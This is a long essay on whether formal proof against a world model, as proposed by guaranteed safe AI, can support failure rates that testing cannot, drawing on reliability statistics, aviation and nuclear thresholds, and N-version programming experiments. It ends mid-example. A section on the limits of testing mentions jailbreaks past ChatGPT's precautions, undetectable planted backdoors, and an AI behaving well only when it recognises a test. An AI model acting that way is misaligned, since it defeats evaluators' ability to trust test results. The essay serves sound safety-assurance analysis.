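# Can proof against a world model establish safety levels that testing cannot?

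## Testing for very rare failures, and proof against a world model

Safety assurance gives developers and regulators evidence, before a system goes into service, that it will not fail dangerously. For most products, this evidence comes mainly from testing. But for the most critical ones, such as the computers that fly an airliner, regulators want a failure rate so low that no practical test programme could confirm it. Specialists in software reliability explained why in the early 1990s.

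Developers of AI systems that could cause large-scale harm now face the same difficulty, and one group of researchers proposes to avoid it with mathematical proof. In their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, engineers write a world model, which is a formal description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. They then prove that, in the model, the AI keeps to a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable.

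A proof against a world model can be correct and still be of little use, because the model may be wrong. Someone has to check the model against reality, and this may be no easier than the impractically long testing that the proof was meant to replace.

### Where one in a billion comes from

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time, usually an hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) sorts failure rates into three bands. A system has low reliability if it fails more than once per thousand hours, moderate reliability if it fails between once per thousand hours and once per ten million hours, and ultra-reliability if it fails less often than that.

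The best-known requirement in the ultra-reliable band comes from civil aviation. A "catastrophic failure condition" is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its average probability should be no more than about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the history of this figure. When British regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they put the existing rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all the systems together. It was impractical to check this total by adding up every hazard, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total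 equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. This implies a hundred million flight hours, or roughly nine hours per aircraft per day. Because an aircraft carries many critical systems, they did not think the requirement unreasonable.

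The FAA treats 10⁻⁹ as an aid to engineering judgement, and the number was not chosen as a rate that tests could confirm. The FAA also expects manufacturers to show that no single failure leads to catastrophe. It concedes that exhaustive testing of complex, highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers may then rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing and reviewing requirements and checking the design against them. This process reduces errors but does not produce a measured failure rate.

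### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose a program receives K inputs an hour, and each input has the same small probability p of triggering a failure. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(Kt). For small p this is very nearly e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

If the program runs for T hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate λ is about 3/T. If λ were 3/T, the probability of a failure-free run of that length would be e^(−3), or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be even lower.

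Supporting a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in this way takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that just meets a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The expected wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, with one unit on test, about 11,400 years with a hundred units, and 114 years with 10,000. Stopping at the first failure gives the shortest possible test, but it carries a high risk of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one. In their field, fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely use more than ten.

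Testers normally fix the bugs they find, and statisticians have built "reliability growth models" to take account of those fixes. The models extrapolate from the failures seen so far to the reliability of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In the first program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed six bugs. But a flight computer that takes ten inputs a second needs a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the ten-hour requirement. If the trend continued to that level, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

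Testing brings diminishing returns even when the models are sound, because faults that cause frequent failures turn up early and get fixed. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each takes a long time to find, and fixing it improves reliability only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

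Butler and Finelli found one exception. The testing required depends on the number of inputs rather than the hours of operation, so a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly can be tested. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years; at one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They ruled this out for flight control, where ten inputs a second is normal, and noted that slower systems usually spend longer computing each answer. They also found that having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote does not solve the problem, because the rate at which versions fail together is itself too low to measure.

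Very long tests look more feasible for AI because software is easy to copy. A million copies running in parallel would complete three billion hours in about four months. But the 3/T limit holds only if the test inputs statistically resemble what the system will meet in service, and a developer who wants billions of hours of realistic surroundings will have to simulate most of them. A simulator is itself a world model, so testers who rely on one need evidence that it is faithful, just as advocates of proof do.

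### What an assessor believed beforehand

The 3/T limit does not depend on what an assessor knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini included this knowledge by starting with the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate and updating them on the test result.

They began with an assessor who knows nothing and gives every possible value of λ equal weight. After t clean hours, this assessor's belief about λ has the density t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that density, which works out at

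t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running a thousand more. It would need to run a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running a billion more. Under the same density, the assessor assigns 95% probability to a failure rate below 3/t, which is also the classical limit.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also worked out what an assessor must believe before testing to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In the cases they report, the assessor must have nearly all of that confidence before the test begins. In one of the least demanding cases, the assessor starts by giving the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test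 raises this to 50%. In the other, the starting figure is even closer to 50%.

Strong prior belief can be legitimate, but it needs grounds. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible grounds, including a development method's perfect record. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the expected probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, which is far too high to support a claim about one in a billion. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later assessment method, takes only the few prior beliefs an assessor can justify and draws the worst conclusion compatible with them.

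They also considered formal proof, but had two reservations. The first was that proofs can contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce that problem considerably. The second, for which they saw no such remedy, was that proofs apply to "some formal description of the product" and its environment, and the real product in the real world may differ from that description. In most branches of engineering, a designer allows for this difference with a margin, such as making a beam thicker than the calculation requires. Software has no obvious equivalent. They allowed that proof might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they judged that there were no such cases.

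### Guaranteed safe AI

Three decades later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) put proof at the centre of a proposal for AI. It gave a common name and definition to several research programmes that had grown up separately. Dalrymple and Skalse's co-authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and specialists in formal verification. The proposed architecture has three parts.

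The world model takes a state of the world and an action by the AI, and returns what may happen next. Formally, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI will observe. Using a set lets the modellers give probabilities where they know the odds and list the possibilities without odds where they don't. Computer scientists call the second case nondeterminism, and the proof then has to cover every possibility on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, so that the model only has to include what a person will do among the things they might do, without predicting it.

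The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm, to each pairing of an AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with a world model. The verifier computes that number, or a bound on it, and ideally produces a proof certificate that others can check. An AI system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range. The developer can train the AI in any way, and it can remain a black box, because the proof concerns its behavior.

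One proposed example is an AI that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may synthesise. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier must certify that the risk from each approved sequence stays below a set bound. Checking the logic of such a certificate may be routine, but whether it protects anyone depends on how much biologists know about which molecules make people ill.

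Dalrymple and colleagues see testing as one part of a portfolio, but argue that it cannot support a high-assurance claim alone. In their favourable example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human having to intervene, so its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. By the arithmetic above, that bound holds with about 63% confidence, and the 95% limit is three failures per million miles. Both figures assume that conditions stay the same, but human drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

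Testing works less well in other cases. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways past its precautions within a day of release. Someone who tampers with a model during training can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. An AI system might also recognise features peculiar to the test environment and behave well only there. This last possibility is the most serious because the 3/T calculation would no longer apply. No number of failure-free hours in testing would provide information about how the system behaves in service.

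They cite bridges as evidence of the value of theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. That is a large improvement, but the resulting rate of about one bridge in 2,500 per year is still far short of ultra-reliability.

### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee relative to a world model means that if the world behaves as the model allows, the AI meets the specification with at least the stated probability. The guarantee does not establish how likely the world is to behave that way, or what the AI will do if there is a model violation, that is, if the world does something the model does not allow.

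The simplest way to account for this is one that Littlewood and Strigini describe for fault-tolerant computers. The probability that an assumption holds in operation is its assumption coverage. A cautious assessor supposes that the system fails every time an assumption breaks, and then

probability of harm ≤ probability of harm within the model + probability of a model violation.

Proof can reduce the first term on the right to zero, but it does not change the second. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation in a footnote. If there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is sound, but ε is an assumed input, and n exceeds thirty million within a year for an AI that acts every second.

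Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also requires the model to cover every future effect of the AI that bears on the specification. A model is sound if it allows everything that really happens in its domain, even if it is otherwise imprecise. Modellers can achieve soundness by over-approximation, which means allowing more than can really occur, but if the model is too permissive, nobody can prove any useful action safe in it and the guarantee is vacuous. As a further protection, Dalrymple and colleagues would add a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model during operation and raises an alarm when they disagree, and a simpler, more trusted fallback controller, which then takes over.

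They anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They reply partly that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets others inspect them. This is an advantage over testing, whose assumptions are mostly left unstated in the choice of test inputs. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must live in a world that permits accurate models, so accurate models must be possible. That may be right, but it doesn't give an assessor grounds for thinking that the particular model being assessed is accurate.

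### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked as intended.

- Level 0 has no world model. Assumptions about the world lie buried in the training data and the code. A chatbot whose makers have only probed it for bad behaviour is at this level.
- Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator, such as a neural network that predicts what a car's cameras will see next. It may predict well, but nobody can read off what it assumes.
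- Level 2 uses a learned system that generates causal models with probabilities attached. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written by hand. Bengio's plan for an AI that spreads its belief over many theories, and shifts it as data arrive, would belong here.
- Level 3 uses probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full. A language model might draft an epidemic simulator, for instance, and epidemiologists would then go through all of it.
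- Level 4 uses models that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. An ambitious version would build them in layers, much as physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.
- Level 5 again has no world model, this time because the specification holds in every possible world. A proof that a translated program gives the same output as the original for every input comes close.

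A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft and car controllers, where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same for human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, and expect that machine learning will have to supply those models. An AI could also do the most widespread harm in these areas, so the most important guarantees would tend to rest on the weakest levels.

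*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that continually refine a predictive model and build from it a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse, so that learning and proof proceed together. It cites methods that already learn world models with a measurable abstraction error. A small measured error is not enough to establish safety, because a model can be accurate almost everywhere and still be wrong in the situation where the AI ends up acting. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes from a survey of 163 works that nobody can infer a world model's safety from its predictive accuracy alone, because an error in one part, such as perception, memory or dynamics, can lead to an unsafe decision.

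### One in a million per year

How strong the evidence for a world model must be depends on what the guarantee claims, and AI has no agreed safety threshold. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear power, where thresholds set decades ago still serve as a reference for other safety-critical systems. Some AI developers specify the size of the harm but not its probability. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of the AI company xAI, which concentrates on misuse that could cause more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage but refers only to a "non-trivial risk" of such events.

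Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for a numerical risk limit, though not a settled standard. In the UK, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed the same figure of one in a million, per reactor-year, as a guideline for a large release of radioactive material, but only for further study. An NRC paper (1998) records that the agency's staff found they could not develop the guideline as intended.

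Here, a failure is catastrophe-relevant if it could kill more than a hundred people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The tolerance for such failures is one in a million per year across all copies of a system in service. This is lenient for harm on the largest scale. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from the radiation limits for small groups of people and argues that an acceptable risk of killing everyone would be far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

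A tolerance of one in a million per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about nine times stricter than the aviation figure for a single failure condition. By the 3/T rule, a developer relying on failure-free operation alone would need three million years of it. Testing more copies shortens the wait only if they outnumber the copies in service, because the tolerance covers the whole deployment. A thousand copies gather test hours a thousand times as fast, but if a thousand are also in service, each may fail only a thousandth as often.

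A proof can replace those three million years only if the second term in the inequality, the probability of a model violation, is also small enough. For an AI that acts once a second, with the same chance of a model violation at each action, that chance would have to stay below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Harmless violations could be more frequent, provided someone can show that they are harmless. Guaranteed safe AI therefore needs evidence, obtainable before the system goes into service, that would justify believing that harmful violations of its world model have a probability below one in a million per year.

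## The case that validating the model meets the same statistical limit

On the most pessimistic view of guaranteed safe AI, proof moves the testing problem to the world model without making it any smaller. The proof establishes what happens if the world model holds. Whether it holds is an empirical question, and answering it by counting observations takes as many years without a failure as direct testing would.

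Designers of fault-tolerant computers have long worked with a version of this problem. In *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, Powell (2004) calculates the probability that a system behaves correctly. He takes the probability that it does so if its designers' assumptions hold and multiplies it by the assumption coverage, which is the probability that those assumptions hold. He then adds a small remainder for cases where an assumption fails but the system still works. Designers cannot rely on this remainder, so the probability of correct behavior they can claim is at most the assumption coverage, however good the proof.

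A broken assumption can account for most of the risk. In one of Powell's examples, a computer consists of several units that each last five years on average, and it has to survive a ten-hour mission. If a failing unit always falls silent, two units are enough to tolerate one failure, and the chance of losing both is about 5 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred leaves the unit running and sending out wrong values, the chance of losing the system rises to about 5 in a million, roughly ninety times higher. Nearly all of that risk comes from the broken assumption. Adding a third unit under the same assumption raises the risk slightly, because one more unit can send out wrong values.

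### Every accident is a model violation

Suppose engineers have proved that the AI causes no harm in any course of events the model allows. If the AI then causes harm in service, the real course of events must be one the model does not allow, a model violation.

Every harm therefore comes with a violation. If H is the event that the AI causes harm during a year of service, and V is the event that at least one violation occurs in that year, then

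P(H) ≤ P(V).

An assessor can try to show that the probability of harm is below δ per year by showing that the probability of a violation is below δ per year. With no other evidence, 95% confidence requires about 3/δ years of operation without a violation. But a year without a violation is also a year without harm, so the same record would have shown directly that the probability of harm is below δ, without the proof or the model.

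Validating the model can't require fewer clean trials than testing the system directly, and it may require more. If a system ran for the whole period with no harms but a few harmless violations of the model, it would pass the direct test, but the model would fail validation. Violations are also harder to notice than accidents, which people usually find out about. To notice a violation, someone has to record everything the model makes predictions about and compare the record with the predictions.

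Data that is easier to collect, such as historical records or the results of human decisions, may not help either. The inequality holds for the AI as it behaves in service, because the situations it encounters determine which parts of the model matter. Historical records and human decisions sample other situations, and a low rate of violations in those may not hold in service.

The derivation also assumes that the safety specification covers every kind of harm that matters. If it leaves one out, that harm can occur without violating the specification, so a clean record for the model is even weaker evidence of safety.

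### A small error at every step

The bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ in the footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how demanding this is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the chance of getting through each step without a violation is at least 1 − ε, and multiplying these chances over n steps gives the bound. When nε is small, the chance of at least one violation is at most about nε.

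An AI that acts once a second takes about 32 million steps in a year, so a tolerance of one in a million requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Showing by sampling that ε is this small takes about 3/ε, or roughly 10¹⁴, steps without a violation. At one step a second, that is three million years, as long as testing the AI directly would take.

The two figures agree because the number of steps cancels out. If the AI takes n steps a year, a tolerance of δ per year requires ε to be δ/n. The assessor then needs 3n/δ clean steps, which take 3/δ years. For an AI that acts once an hour, ε is much larger, at about 10⁻¹⁰, but each sample takes an hour, so the total is still three million years. Sampling gets quicker only if the assessor can run steps faster than they occur in service, usually in a simulator that itself needs validating.

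The footnote's reasoning applies to errors that could newly appear at each step. Other errors are present from the start, such as a mechanism that the modellers left out. An assessor who puts the chance of such an omission at one in a thousand shouldn't compound it over 32 million steps, because the mechanism is missing at every step or at none. The omission therefore adds at most one in a thousand to the probability of a violation, however long the AI runs. This bound is far lower than compounding would give, but it is still a thousand times too high for a tolerance of one in a million.

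### Models that give probabilities

Many world models assign probabilities to outcomes and rule out very few. If a model puts a pump's failure rate at one in 10,000 starts and the real rate is one in 1,000, no single failure contradicts the model, but any risk calculated from it may be badly wrong.

The usual measure of such a disagreement is the total-variation distance. This is the largest gap, over all possible events, between the probability that the model assigns and the real one. Harm is one of those events, so

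real probability of harm ≤ modelled probability of harm + total-variation distance.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) bounds how quickly this distance can grow. (Abate also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.) If two systems' probabilities match at each step to within ε, in a sense the paper defines, then the total-variation distance between their possible histories over k steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is never more than kε. This is the same expression as in the footnote, and here it covers a model that is slightly off at every step as well as one that is occasionally wrong.

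Some pairs of systems reach this bound, so nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the systems. The bound also depends on the definition of a match. Under a looser definition that other researchers have used, the error in the probability of reaching some state can go to 1 within two steps, however small ε is.

Bian and Abate mainly use the result to compare a detailed mathematical model with a simplified one. For finite models, an algorithm can compute ε from the two descriptions. The real world has no such description, so comparing a model with it requires estimating ε from observations.

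Another of their theorems shows how little each observation contributes. When a fair coin toss decides between two systems and an ideal observer sees one complete history from the chosen system, the observer identifies it correctly with probability 1/2 + d/2, where d is the total-variation distance between the two. For a distance of one in a million, that probability is 50.00005%.

The number of histories an assessor needs depends on where the model and reality disagree. In the easiest case, the model gives zero probability to something that really happens in one history in a million. The assessor then needs about three million histories for a 95% chance of seeing it, which again means three million years of observation if each history lasts a year. If the model gives a probability of 50% and the real one is 50.0001%, the number needed is closer to a trillion.

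Total-variation distance can be needlessly strict because it also counts disagreements about harmless events. An assessor could measure only the model's error in the probability of harm, but that requires measuring the real probability of harm, which brings the assessor back to testing the system directly.

### Software that fails together

Software engineers had already tried to replace a test too long to run with a calculation from a model. In N-version programming, separately written versions of a program vote on each output. If the versions fail independently, an engineer can measure each one's failure rate in a test of reasonable length and calculate from those rates how often two will fail at once.

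Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions that each fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the probability of failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the ultra-reliable band. The result depends on assuming independence, and this assumption serves as the world model here. Without it, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

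In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs, which they thought might represent about twenty years of operational use, and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

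Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistakes. They cautioned that the result concerned one small application, and that voting might still be worthwhile if engineers allowed for shared faults.

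Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They requested a program from each of 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the screening. On a million inputs, these had 429 joint failures, compared with an expected 115. Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures.

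That is a useful gain, but if failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been below one. A clean record over a million inputs supports only an upper limit of about three failures per million. That does not show that a group is ultra-reliable, because a flight computer can take a million inputs in little more than a day.

Butler and Finelli argued that if engineers dropped the independence assumption and instead modeled how the versions' failures are related, nobody could validate the model at the failure rates that matter. The model would need a formula for calculating the rate of joint failure from quantities engineers can measure. No physical law provides this formula, because the errors come from programmers' reasoning. Experimenters could look for one only in systems that fail often enough to produce data, and they would then have to assume that it still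 held where failures are too rare to observe.

In their example of the danger, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a hundred years of testing would probably still show no joint failures, and the engineers would conclude that their model was right. Experiments can expose a model whose errors are large enough to show up at ordinary failure rates, but they can't confirm that a model is accurate in the ultra-reliable range. Littlewood and Strigini likewise said that measuring dependence directly would lead back to the black-box testing problem that "has already defeated us".

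How much of this applies to world models depends on what they model. Butler and Finelli's pessimism rests partly on the lack of laws governing programmers' mistakes. A model of a motor or a chemical reaction can use well-supported laws, but a model of how people will respond to an AI is much closer to the software case.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

The difficulty so far has been the number of trials. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reach a similar place without counting any. They start from the observation that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

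P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the report puts the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

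It is fairly generous to assume that only one paper in a thousand is flawed. Many flawed papers go unnoticed, and Ord and colleagues cite a study of the biomedical literature which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as the top ones.

"Probing the Improbable" separates three places where an argument can go wrong: the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculation. Formal verification is a very strong defence against errors in the calculation, but it doesn't protect against errors in the theory or the model. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and fallout killed a member of a Japanese fishing crew. A machine-checked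 proof from that model would have given the same wrong yield.

AI-written world models are a more recent example. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues had five language models write formal models of nine simple games from plain English descriptions. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict automatic audit for internal consistency, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference model. The main error was adding structure that the reference lacked.

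Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since the comparison penalises reasonable differences in how people divide the same game into states. The comparison also looked only three moves ahead, so it could have missed errors. Either way, a model can pass every formal check and still describe a different game. Comparing models written by several AIs might catch some of these errors, but the shared failures that Ron and colleagues found suggest that others would appear in every model.

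Ord and colleagues argue that when a reported risk is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it should raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. This is their reply to the objection that the true risk could just as well be lower than reported. They also apply this reasoning to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported figures at face value, a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ still rises to about 10⁻⁷.

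Their argument is weaker on the other unknown, the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, as their own main example shows. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State started up, physicists assessed whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their reasoning took about 30 steps and relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had done no visible damage. Five years after the collider started up, two researchers pointed out a gap in this reasoning. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. When the researchers corrected for this, they got a lower limit on the risk, 10⁻¹² per year.

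The safety argument was flawed, but its conclusion was still correct. That must be common, because most things that people wrongly argue are safe are in fact safe. If the model behind an AI's safety proof had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the AI could still meet a tolerance of one in a million per year, provided the probability of catastrophe given a flawed model was below one in a thousand per year. Ord and colleagues say that few people would claim to have much idea of this probability for the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody has measured it for AI either, and it presumably depends on how capable the AI is and what it controls.

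### Where the statistical argument stops

The inequality P(H) ≤ P(V) follows from logic, but the figure of three million years holds only if the assessor treats the model as a black box and learns about it by waiting for it to fail. An assessor with justified prior beliefs about the model may need fewer years without a failure, and there are other ways to learn about a model.

One way to detect a bad model is to look for violations that do no harm. Violations are at least as common as harms and may be far more common, so they can reveal a bad model early. If they occur about once a year, three years of operation will reveal at least one with 95% probability, perhaps long before anyone gets hurt. For other risk estimates, Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check, comparing any predictions the theory makes about smaller, more frequent accidents with the record.

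Harmless violations can be used to set a limit on harmful ones only if the assessor knows what proportion of violations lead to harm. Suppose only one in a thousand does. Then a tolerance of one harm in a million years allows one violation in a thousand years, which an assessor can check with 3,000 years without a violation instead of three million years without harm. But to establish that proportion by counting, the assessor would need to see about 3,000 violations pass without harm, and at one violation every thousand years that would take three million years.

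This reduces the testing needed only if the limit on the proportion of violations that cause harm comes from another source. Engineers might show, for example, that harm requires a large deviation from the model and that small deviations die away. They can also cause violations deliberately, by cutting off a sensor or feeding it false readings, and observe the results. This avoids the wait for violations to arise naturally, but it assumes that staged violations resemble those that will occur in service. Yu's survey identifies measurements that researchers need to connect a world model's behaviour to safety in operation.

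The other way to avoid the limit is to test the model in parts. Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers could probably test components to estimate the coverage of an assumption about how they fail. Sensors are cheap enough to test by the thousand, and engineers can often run them faster in tests than they will run in service. This is rarely possible for a complete system in its real surroundings.

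Whether the parts can be tested to the required level depends on how they combine. If a guarantee needs a hundred assumptions to hold at once, each can have only a hundredth of the tolerated failure probability, or one in a hundred million per year. If harm requires two separate protections to fail in the same year, each can have a failure probability of one in a thousand, and 3,000 years without failure on each would be enough evidence. British nuclear guidelines lead designers towards this second arrangement. Littlewood and Strigini report that the guidelines never allow an assumed failure probability better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so plants need separate protection as well.

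Multiplying the two probabilities again requires the independence assumption that Knight and Leveson's data contradicted. The assumption is more plausible for some parts of a system than for others. Butler and Finelli accept it for hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies, although even there they call it "not provable or testable". Powell introduces further assumptions when he divides up those a system depends on. He gives one of them a probability of 1 as an axiom, and treats message delays as independent of the other failures.

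### The reply that every method needs assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world. They go further and argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

This is a good reply to someone who would rather rely on testing. A tester assumes that the test inputs resemble those the AI will meet in use and that the AI behaves the same way in testing as in use. Those assumptions are as hard to confirm as a world model, so the statistical limit is no reason to prefer tests to proof. A developer who does both is better off than one who only tests, because the proof can remove design errors and leaves a list of assumptions that other people can challenge one at a time.

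Testing in real surroundings still has one advantage, which is that it exposes the AI to things no modeller thought of. A list of assumptions includes only those that somebody noticed they were making.

The reply is much less useful to a regulator who wants evidence that the risk is below one in a million per year. Showing that other methods can't supply that evidence doesn't supply it. The reply is equally consistent with the conclusion that no method can yet support such a claim for a complex AI, in which case society has to accept a larger or unknown risk or keep the system out of service. Butler and Finelli reached much the same position in 1993. They saw a choice between lowering the requirement to something testable and giving up on measuring it, and found neither appealing.

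Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. This covers any doubt the modellers can write down, such as a range for a parameter or two rival theories of how a disease spreads, but it can't cover every doubt. Ord and colleagues explain that we can allow for an error in one part of an argument within the argument itself, but we need a separate argument to allow for an error in the whole. For a world model, that separate argument has to include the probability of a model violation, and counting years without a violation is far too slow a way to find it.

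## The case that the model need only be cautious, not exact

Engineers choose the model, so they can make violations rarer by choosing one that allows more conditions. The statistical objection rests on the assumption that an assessor has to discover the rate of violations. For example, a model that assumes a dry road is wrong whenever it rains. If the model instead allows any road from dry to wet, rain does not violate it, and nobody has to find out how often it rains.

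The main reply from advocates of guaranteed safe AI is that a cautious world model is enough. In their definition of the approach, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a world model that over-approximates the AI's future effects "if feasible". Nora Ammann, a co-author, has defended the idea in detail against critics, arguing that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49, and a proof that relies only on the 50-degree limit holds either way.

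If the model allows everything that really happens, a proof of safety in the model also holds in reality, because harm could occur only if something happened that the model rules out. This argument doesn't depend on the probability of any outcome, so it avoids the accumulation of small probability errors that Bian and Abate's bound describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal test of soundness for a simplified model. Whenever the world moves one step from one state to another, the model must be able to reach a description of the new state from a description of the old one, both in the model's terms. A model can still pass if it also reaches descriptions of outcomes that never occur.

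### Braking on an unknown road

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and brakes as hard as the road allows. Ignoring reaction time, its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At a friction of 0.7, typical of dry asphalt, the vehicle stops in 7.3 metres. At 0.3 it needs 17 metres, and at 0.1, roughly the friction on ice, it needs 51 metres.

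An exact model would give the friction of every stretch of road. A sound one only needs a range that contains it, and since less friction always means a longer stop, the proof depends only on the lower end of the range. If the vehicle can be sure of 20 clear metres ahead, the choice of lower limit determines how fast it may go:

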